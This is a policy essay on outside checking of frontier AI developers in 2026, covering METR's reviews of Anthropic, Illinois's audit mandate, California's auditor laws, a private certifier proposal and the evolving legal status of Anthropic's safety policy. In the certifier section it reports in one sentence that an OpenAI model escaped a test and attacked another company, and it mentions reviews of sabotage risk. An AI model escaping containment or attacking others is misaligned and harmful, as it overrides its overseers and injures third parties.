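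Support for outside checking grew quickly in 2026. Illinois passed a law requiring audits, California passed two laws about auditors, and six companies promised the White House they would hire external auditors by the end of the year. These measures involve different kinds of work, though people often call all of it "third-party assessment".

### Testing, auditing and accrediting

A tester finds out what a model can do or whether anyone can get around its safeguards. An auditor checks whether a company did what its framework says. An accreditor decides whether testers and auditors are competent and independent.

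Suppose a developer promises to give every new model a virology exam and to hold back any model that scores above 60%. A tester would run the exam or look for dangers that it misses. An auditor would check that the developer examined every model, recorded the scores accurately and held back any that scored above 60%. An accreditor would ask whether the auditor understands such exams and whether it sells the developer other services.

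A developer can pass its audit and do badly in testing, or the reverse. If it had set its limit at 95%, it could release a dangerous model and still pass the audit. It would fail the audit if it forgot to examine a small, harmless model, even though nobody was at risk.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic fall somewhere between testing and auditing. Anthropic wrote reports on how much risk its models posed, and METR judged whether the evidence supported their conclusions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version. METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but objected to the reasoning in several places.

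In May, METR (2026) published a harsher review of another report, on the risk of Anthropic's models automating AI research. METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also published an updated review, anticipating changes by Anthropic to the public report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

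Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the largest review, in which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

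METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate is uncertain partly because the main benchmark index gave a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic's models but 1.4 for models from all developers. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Both estimates matter for Anthropic's automated-R&D threshold, although the policy uses a different baseline to measure progress.

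Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they relied on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

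Even so, the review revealed uncertainty that readers could not have seen in Anthropic's public report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. The public wording was defensible, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

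METR's terms with other companies have been looser. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with several developers in which any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore could not tell whether an absent company had never taken part or had left because it disliked METR's conclusions. METR called the terms an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which companies had to approve certain evaluation reports, but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

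### Illinois requires audits

The Illinois General Assembly made yearly outside audits of large frontier developers compulsory from 2028. A company that newly qualifies gets at least 90 days before the duty applies. The requirement has "no analog" in New York or California law, according to Latham & Watkins.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety and must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which govern how it conducts the audit. It checks whether the developer complies with the part of the act that requires a framework, including the duty to follow that framework. The auditor can therefore report that a developer skipped a test it had promised, but a developer that ran the test has complied even if the test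 was too easy.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. Braithwaite wanted government inspectors to ask much the same question about a company's compliance group. Illinois instead gives the job to a private firm that the company selects, and does not require anyone to tell the state when managers overrule their safety staff.

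The auditor is entitled to more access than METR was, because the company must provide all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact trade secrets and other sensitive material. A private auditor may therefore know more about a developer's compliance than the state does. However, the act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them.

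A company faces no penalty for a bad audit alone. The attorney general can seek penalties from a company that has no audit or that violates its framework, and an auditor's finding that the company broke a promise would be good evidence that it violated its framework.

In the earlier formula for the expected penalty, *d* × *v* × *F*, the audit mainly raises *d*, the chance that the state finds out about a breach. Suppose it raises *d* from 30% to 80% while the maximum fine stays at $1 million. If a company's rule is precise and the state has a 90% chance of proving a breach, the expected penalty rises from $270,000 to $720,000. If the rule is vague and the chance of proof is 10%, the expected penalty rises only from $30,000 to $80,000. A vague rule would then save the company $640,000 in expected penalties, compared with $240,000 before the audit. Audits could therefore make frameworks vaguer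 if nothing controls the wording. The risk of public embarrassment might counter this, since an auditor could write that a promise was too vague to check.

### California regulates the auditors

In contrast to Illinois, California enacted two laws on September 9, 2026 about the people who check AI companies, but neither requires a developer to hire them.

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| What the state does | Registers AI auditors | Designates expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" |
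| Responsible body | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency |
| Deadline | Registry by January 1, 2029 | Application rules and criteria by January 1, 2028 |
| Standards for the work | Widely recognized industry standards, where suitable ones exist | Metrics and methods that each organization proposes when it applies |
| Must a developer use one? | No, but only a registered auditor may do an audit that the act covers | No |

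CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the text of the law on the registry. The law covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which would probably include an audit of a framework under SB 53. Auditors register by supplying their contact details, certifications, operating procedures and a description of up to 500 words. Nobody checks their competence first, so registration is much weaker than accreditation.

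The rules on conduct are more demanding. Registered auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the past year, had a significant role at the company in the matter being audited. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterward. Audit reports must describe gaps in the evidence and state whether the company followed the internal safety standards covered by the audit. The auditor gives the report to the company, and the act does not require anyone to publish it. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can refer the case to the attorney general and, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem, remove it from the registry.

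SB 813 changed much more on its way through the legislature. The earliest AI version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have had the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have been a defense if someone sued the developer over harm from the model. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to rebut. By June 2026 the bill had a new design, with a seven-member state commission that would have written a minimum standard for compliance and an advanced standard for safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

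The final law has neither the legal protection nor the commission. The agency will judge applicants by their expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. It will first consult working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. If a developer is in court over harm from its AI, an audit that met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers therefore have only a limited incentive to commission an assessment.

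Neither law creates accredited self-regulation in Black's sense, because nobody vouches for the framework, although a public agency may vouch for the checker. Both laws also require the agency to publish a disclaimer of state endorsement.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws, according to MLex (2026). The software industry group BSA objected that California was building an auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company preferred federal requirements, but that California could help establish the rules in the meantime. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would require outside audits and override new state requirements on the subject, but it had not advanced by September. California's two laws do not require independent testing, which the state's agency recommended in November.

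### Private certifiers

A more ambitious design lets private bodies write the standards. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the following system:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses several private governance bodies, which must be independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes its own technical standards for safety and security.
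3. A developer may choose a body and ask it for certification. The body audits the developer once a year.
4. Certified developers are protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The body can withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission can withdraw the body's license.

The earliest version of SB 813 resembled this system. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill. He argues that courts do not hold a phone company responsible when customers commit fraud by phone, and that a model with general intelligence can be misused in even more ways. The protection he proposes would not cover a developer's own use of its models. If a model escaped from a test and attacked another company, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026, the victim could still sue.

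Developers who can choose their certifier have an incentive to choose the most lenient one. To counter this, Ball would have every developer lose protection if its certifier loses its license. Suppose the protection is worth $50 million a year to a developer, and a lenient certifier would save it $10 million in compliance costs. If leniency raises the chance of losing the license by 25 percentage points, the developer's expected loss is $12.5 million, so the strict certifier is the better choice. If leniency raises the chance by only 10 points, the expected loss is $5 million, and the developer is still better off with the lenient certifier.

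The system therefore needs a commission that is willing to withdraw licenses. Ball calls withdrawal a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. There are about a dozen frontier developers, and most of them might share one or two certifiers, so withdrawing a certifier's license could expose half the industry to lawsuits. A commission might well hesitate, and the developers would know that.

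The proposal is best classified as co-regulation in the wider sense. Legislation would set the goal of preventing physical harm and loss of property, private bodies would write the rules, and a public commission would oversee them. It would not meet the EU's 2003 definition, because the commission could not take over and write the rules itself. It is also not self-regulation by the developer, because the developer would choose among rules written by others.

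### Does outside checking end self-regulation?

Whether a company that answers to outsiders still regulates itself depends on who chooses and pays the checker, whose standard the checker applies, and what happens after a bad finding.

Whether outside reviewers are paid seems to matter less than what they are allowed to see and publish. METR took no fee, but Anthropic decided what it could publish. An Illinois auditor will be paid but will have a legal right to see the documents. Auditors who want their contracts renewed will still have a reason to be lenient, even with a ban on fees that depend on results. Anthropic has proposed stronger terms than METR had. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for regulation would require developers to engage an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted risk report and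 the most capable models. The evaluator would judge whether redactions were appropriate and could publish criticism, but not confidential information. Developers would still choose the evaluator, so this would remain a form of verified self-regulation, though with a better verifier.

The classification depends mostly on who wrote the standard the auditor uses. A company audited against its own framework is still regulating itself, however strict the auditor is, while a company audited against someone else's standard is following other people's rules.

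A developer has the final say over its own rules as long as it can either change its framework or switch auditors, although auditors partly write those rules by interpreting them. If a framework promises "appropriate" testing, someone has to decide what is appropriate, and several auditors who reach the same answer may create a standard that no developer wrote. Lawyers and accountants have shaped many vague rules this way. But a developer that dislikes the answer can change its framework, and in Illinois it can also hire a different auditor the next year.

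The consequences of outside checks range from publicity to a ban. METR's criticism of Anthropic mainly affected the company's reputation and what it wrote next. Five days after METR's November reports appeared, Anthropic declared that it had met its automated-R&D threshold, but it gave other reasons for doing so, so it is hard to know how much METR contributed. In Illinois, a company could be fined after a bad audit, but only for breaking a promise it had chosen to make.

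Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for a much stronger consequence. In a June 2026 essay that the committee quotes, he compares AI models to airplanes and calls for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated R&D. He wants the authorities to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards. Under such a law, a company could keep its own framework, but passing its own tests would no longer be enough to release a model.

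## How the classification of one company's framework changed from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy before any law required one, and has kept a version in force ever since. Between 2023 and 2026 the company also signed a European code, came under a California statute and filed to sell shares to the public. These events changed the policy's legal position less than might be expected, because at the end of 2025 Anthropic wrote a second document for the law to apply to.

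### One document, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, the company's policy fit voluntary self-regulation on nearly every classification question. After the Seoul summit in May 2024, the company was also keeping a promise to governments by having the policy.

Anthropic began to loosen its framework long before anyone could enforce it. The first version committed the company to evaluating its models every three months, spending 1% of compute on drawing out their best performance, and leaving a margin wide enough to cover a sixfold increase in effective computing power. In October 2024, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic replaced the last two numbers with general requirements and lengthened the interval to six months. It explained that new research quickly outdated specific methods and that the science of testing could not yet support a precise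 margin. It also admitted that in one area it had never designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. The same revision made the framework stricter in other ways, adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and requiring a positive case that a model was far from danger.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the framework's central promise, a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

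That summer Anthropic signed the EU's Code of Practice, which obliges signatories to have a framework and follow it. On August 28, nearly four weeks after the European duties took effect, Anthropic (2025) still listed the policy under its voluntary commitments. The label was defensible in the everyday sense of "voluntary", since nobody has to sign the Code and the AI Act itself does not mention frameworks. It was already doubtful in Black's sense, because Anthropic had promised the EU to keep a framework in order to show that it met a legal duty.

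### A second document for the law

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, becoming the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The framework sorts models into tiers by capability and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

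Anthropic said that its compliance framework is for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy". The policy describes what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. In a footnote, the company declines to use California's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It uses the term in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats.

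By Anthropic's own account, then, the more ambitious promises are voluntary. The automated-R&D threshold, the regular Risk Reports and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's say over outside reviewers are all part of the policy. If California can enforce only the compliance framework, the attorney general could not sue Anthropic for failing to build the central logs of AI development that it planned for a model past that threshold. The compliance framework is broader than the policy in at least one respect, because it covers cyberattacks and none of the policy's four thresholds does.

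A court might not accept the split, because SB 53 defines a framework by its contents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may still be enforceable for the same reason. A plan to prevent an engineered pandemic is also a plan to prevent more than 50 deaths, whatever definition the company prefers. Anthropic could answer that it has published the one framework the act requires, covering ten topics, and that penalizing companies for extra promises would only lead them to delete those promises. The argument about penalties seems slightly stronger as policy than as a reading of the text, and no court has decided the point.

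Some legal limits apply even to a voluntary policy. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them, so Anthropic could drop a plan from the policy, but it would risk breaking the law if it falsely claimed to have carried the plan out.

### The revisions of 2026

In its December announcement, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensured such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it abandoned the central commitment of its policy, though not quietly. Version 3.0 replaced the promise to hold back any model without adequate safeguards with three promises that depend on competitors:

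- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
- If every competitor near the frontier can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their protections, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

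Four smaller revisions followed by July.

| Version | Looser | Stricter | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February 24 | The promise to hold back depends on competitors; some safeguards became recommendations to the industry | Public Risk Reports, a roadmap of goals, outside review of some reports | If one company pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace |
| 3.1, April 2 | Nothing clear | A clearer automated-R&D threshold; a reminder that the company may pause even when the policy does not require it | Readers had found the wording unclear |
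| 3.2, April 29 | Nothing | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None given |
| 3.3, May 26 | Unclear: a reworded threshold for novel weapons | Unclear | To track the threat better |
| 3.4, July 8 | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, not all staff with regular clearance | The company must disclose each redaction | Some information is too sensitive for a growing staff |

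Anthropic must commission an outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-R&D threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders or the Trust decide whether it omits too much, and the company relies on employees who have read the full report to object if that decision is wrong. The July change reduced the number of people who read the full report, so fewer could object. The new duty to disclose redactions changed little in practice, since the previous report had already met it.

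GovAI found that version 3.0 did not lower any existing safeguards, and thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz objected that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

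They disagree partly about whether the old text was a plan or a promise. It can fairly be read as a plan, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend it. But a promise to stop at a certain point means little if the company withdraws it on approaching that point, and the timing of the rewrite raises that concern. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, Anthropic wrote that ruling out the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, full automation of entry-level work, was "becoming increasingly difficult".

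The rewrite would have been legal even if the policy had been the company's SB 53 framework. The act requires a company to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, and Anthropic did both at once. Keeping the policy separate from its SB 53 framework therefore protects the company when it breaks a rule in the policy, but makes little difference to its freedom to change the rules.

### What the share sale adds

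On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. Its executives had often written such warnings in essays, but the company is liable for what it says in a prospectus.

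Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or omitted a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose Anthropic sold 100 million shares at $100, and the price fell to $70 when investors learned that the company had misdescribed its safeguards. The buyers could claim up to $3 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had other causes. By comparison, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

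This liability extends to the voluntary policy because Anthropic described the policy to investors. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) summarizes a November 2 amendment in which the company wrote that it might imminently meet the automated-R&D threshold, that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it happened, and that it might rewrite the policy. The filing a week earlier had no such warning, and eight days later Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

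That declaration is partly an opinion because it rests on the company's expectations for future models. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about the basis for that opinion. The filing omits the details behind Anthropic's forecast, and a shareholder's lawyer might well ask for them.

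Securities law protects investors from surprises but does not directly protect the public. If Anthropic dropped a costly safeguard and its shares rose, no investor would have a loss to claim. The company can also make it harder for investors to complain about a rewritten policy by warning them beforehand that it may rewrite it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Although the board must consult the Trust before changing the policy, this power makes the Trust a weaker check than it may appear.

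### The eight questions, step by step

In the table, "policy" means the Responsible Scaling Policy. The two documents need separate answers from January 2026.

| Question | September 2023: first policy | August 2025: EU Code signed | January 2026: SB 53 in force | August 2026: EU enforcement | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does law require the rules? | No | Not directly; the Code does | Compliance framework: yes. Policy: no | Unchanged | Unchanged |
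| Who writes them? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Must a public body ratify them? | No | No; the AI Office receives a copy | No | No | No |
| Does law set a floor? | No | Article 55, with detail from the Code | Compliance framework: also SB 53's ten topics. Policy: no floor of its own | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Who checks? | Anthropic | Anthropic, in dialogue with the AI Office | Also California's attorney general, after the fact | The AI Office can also demand information and access to models | Also METR, and an auditor due by December 31 |
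| Who punishes, and how? | Nobody, except the FTC for deception | The same; EU fines were a year away | Compliance framework: California, up to $1 million per violation | Also the Commission, for breaches of the Act | Also shareholders, if the prospectus misled them |
| Did government pressure produce them? | Little | Partly, through the Act | Compliance framework: yes. Policy: partly | Unchanged | Also the White House accord |
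| One firm or a group? | One firm | One firm | One firm | One firm | One firm |
| Closest type | Voluntary | Single-firm self-regulation under a co-regulatory code | Compliance framework: mandated. Policy: close to voluntary | Unchanged, with stronger backing from the EU | Unchanged, but outsiders now partly verify the policy |

Anthropic wrote every version of both documents, and no public body has ever had the power to reject one. Almost all the changes concern how compliance is checked and how violations are punished. The August 2026 change did not yet apply to models already on the market a year earlier.

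### The incentive to promise less

A company can promise a safeguard, practice it without promising, or do neither. Making promises enforceable raises the price of the first option only. Let *B* be what a public promise is worth to the company in trust from customers, recruits and officials. Let *q* be the chance that the company slips and the state proves it, *F* the fine, and *R* the damage to its reputation from an official finding. The company gains from promising only if

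*B* > *q* × (*F* + *R*).

If there is a 5% chance that a company is proven to have broken a promise, California's maximum fine adds an expected $50,000 to the cost of making it. That is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so most of the deterrent has to come from *R*. The EU's fines are far larger, but they punish breaches of the Act, so deleting a promise does not remove the duty behind it. The incentive to delete promises should therefore be fairly weak in both places. It would be strongest under a law that imposed large fines, let companies write their own rules and set no minimum requirements.

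Anthropic's record partly fits the theory. Its compliance framework is binding, and its policy is now full of plans, public goals and recommendations that the company describes as less than commitments. But the timing does not fit. Anthropic removed its most precise numbers in 2024, when there was no law to enforce them. It also endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Weakening the policy in February 2026 gave it no legal protection because, in the company's view, SB 53 applies only to the compliance framework. Competition and thresholds that were getting close explain the 2026 change better.

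Anthropic has sometimes done more than it promised. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company finished one roadmap goal, an automated way of finding gaps in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, almost three months early. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is good evidence against the idea that Anthropic does as little as it can, but weak evidence against the incentive, which concerns what the company promises. Because Anthropic had not promised to pause, it can resume without breaking a promise.

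OpenAI has made the same split, with its Frontier Governance Framework for legal duties and its Preparedness Framework for everything else. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how the incentive could work. The Midas Project based its complaint on the "High" label that OpenAI had applied as a precaution, so it would have had no complaint if OpenAI had waited for proof. But about seven months later OpenAI placed Astra in the more demanding "Critical" category, so the complaint did not deter it from using cautious labels. OpenAI had loosened its framework in April 2025, before SB 53 passed. It stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

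Google DeepMind's framework has had a similar condition since February 2025, when the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU's Code had named two months earlier. One would expect this sequence if a legal minimum leads companies to promise more, though the Code may not have been the cause.

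There is little sign that enforceable law made the three companies less ambitious overall, but better evidence that it influenced which document they put their ambitions in.

### A smaller developer and a Chinese one

Suppose a startup trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $400 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027. SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue, so the startup needs no framework in California until January 1, 2028. If it publishes one earlier, the framework is voluntary there, and the state cannot punish the startup for ignoring it, only for making false statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic praised this exemption for sparing smaller companies unnecessary burdens. Because the duty starts in the January after a company's revenue passes $500 million, a growing company could also have anywhere from a few weeks to most of a year to trim its promises before they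 become enforceable.

If the startup sells the same model in Europe, it gets no such exemption, because the EU's computing threshold is lower and does not depend on revenue. The same document could therefore be voluntary under California law and the startup's main evidence that it complies with EU law.

A Chinese developer selling a model above that threshold in the EU has the same duties as Anthropic, and must appoint a representative there. If it has not signed the Code, it must, like Meta, show the Commission another adequate way of managing the risks. This would be a change for companies such as Zhipu AI, which promised to publish a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments but was not among the twelve signatories that had done so by the spring of 2025.

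Enforcement would be harder. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights, and the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model but cannot recall copies already downloaded. A fine also has less effect on a company with few assets in Europe. China requires public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register with regulators, mainly out of concern about their content. This is a kind of prior approval of the service, but not of the company's safety framework.

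### Is "industry self-regulation" still accurate?

Some recent papers still treat self-regulation and regulation as separate categories. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) studies how to govern AI models while they are running rather than during training. It considers twenty mechanisms under four scenarios, with "industry self-regulation" and domestic regulation as different scenarios. Its table of laws and codes that use computing thresholds lists the EU AI Act, the American executive order that Trump revoked, and a non-statutory British code. The table omits SB 53, which had been in force for eight months when the paper appeared. Without that law, American developers' frameworks look purely private, and the table leaves out the most important recent change, which is that a company can be fined for breaking a rule it wrote itself.

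As Ansari points out, this change does not reach every highly capable model. Every threshold in his table depends on training compute, as SB 53's does, but a developer can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and choosing the best. In his example, a developer might reach a capability with 10²⁴ training operations instead of the usual 10²⁶ by using more computing power when the model runs. Such a model would fall below both California's threshold and the EU's. Unless the Commission designated it individually, its developer's framework would be purely self-regulation, however dangerous the model was.

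His separate category also fits the voluntary half of Anthropic's arrangement, as does Rost's classification of the developers' commitments as private self-governance. Neither fits the compliance framework, which exists because a statute requires it.
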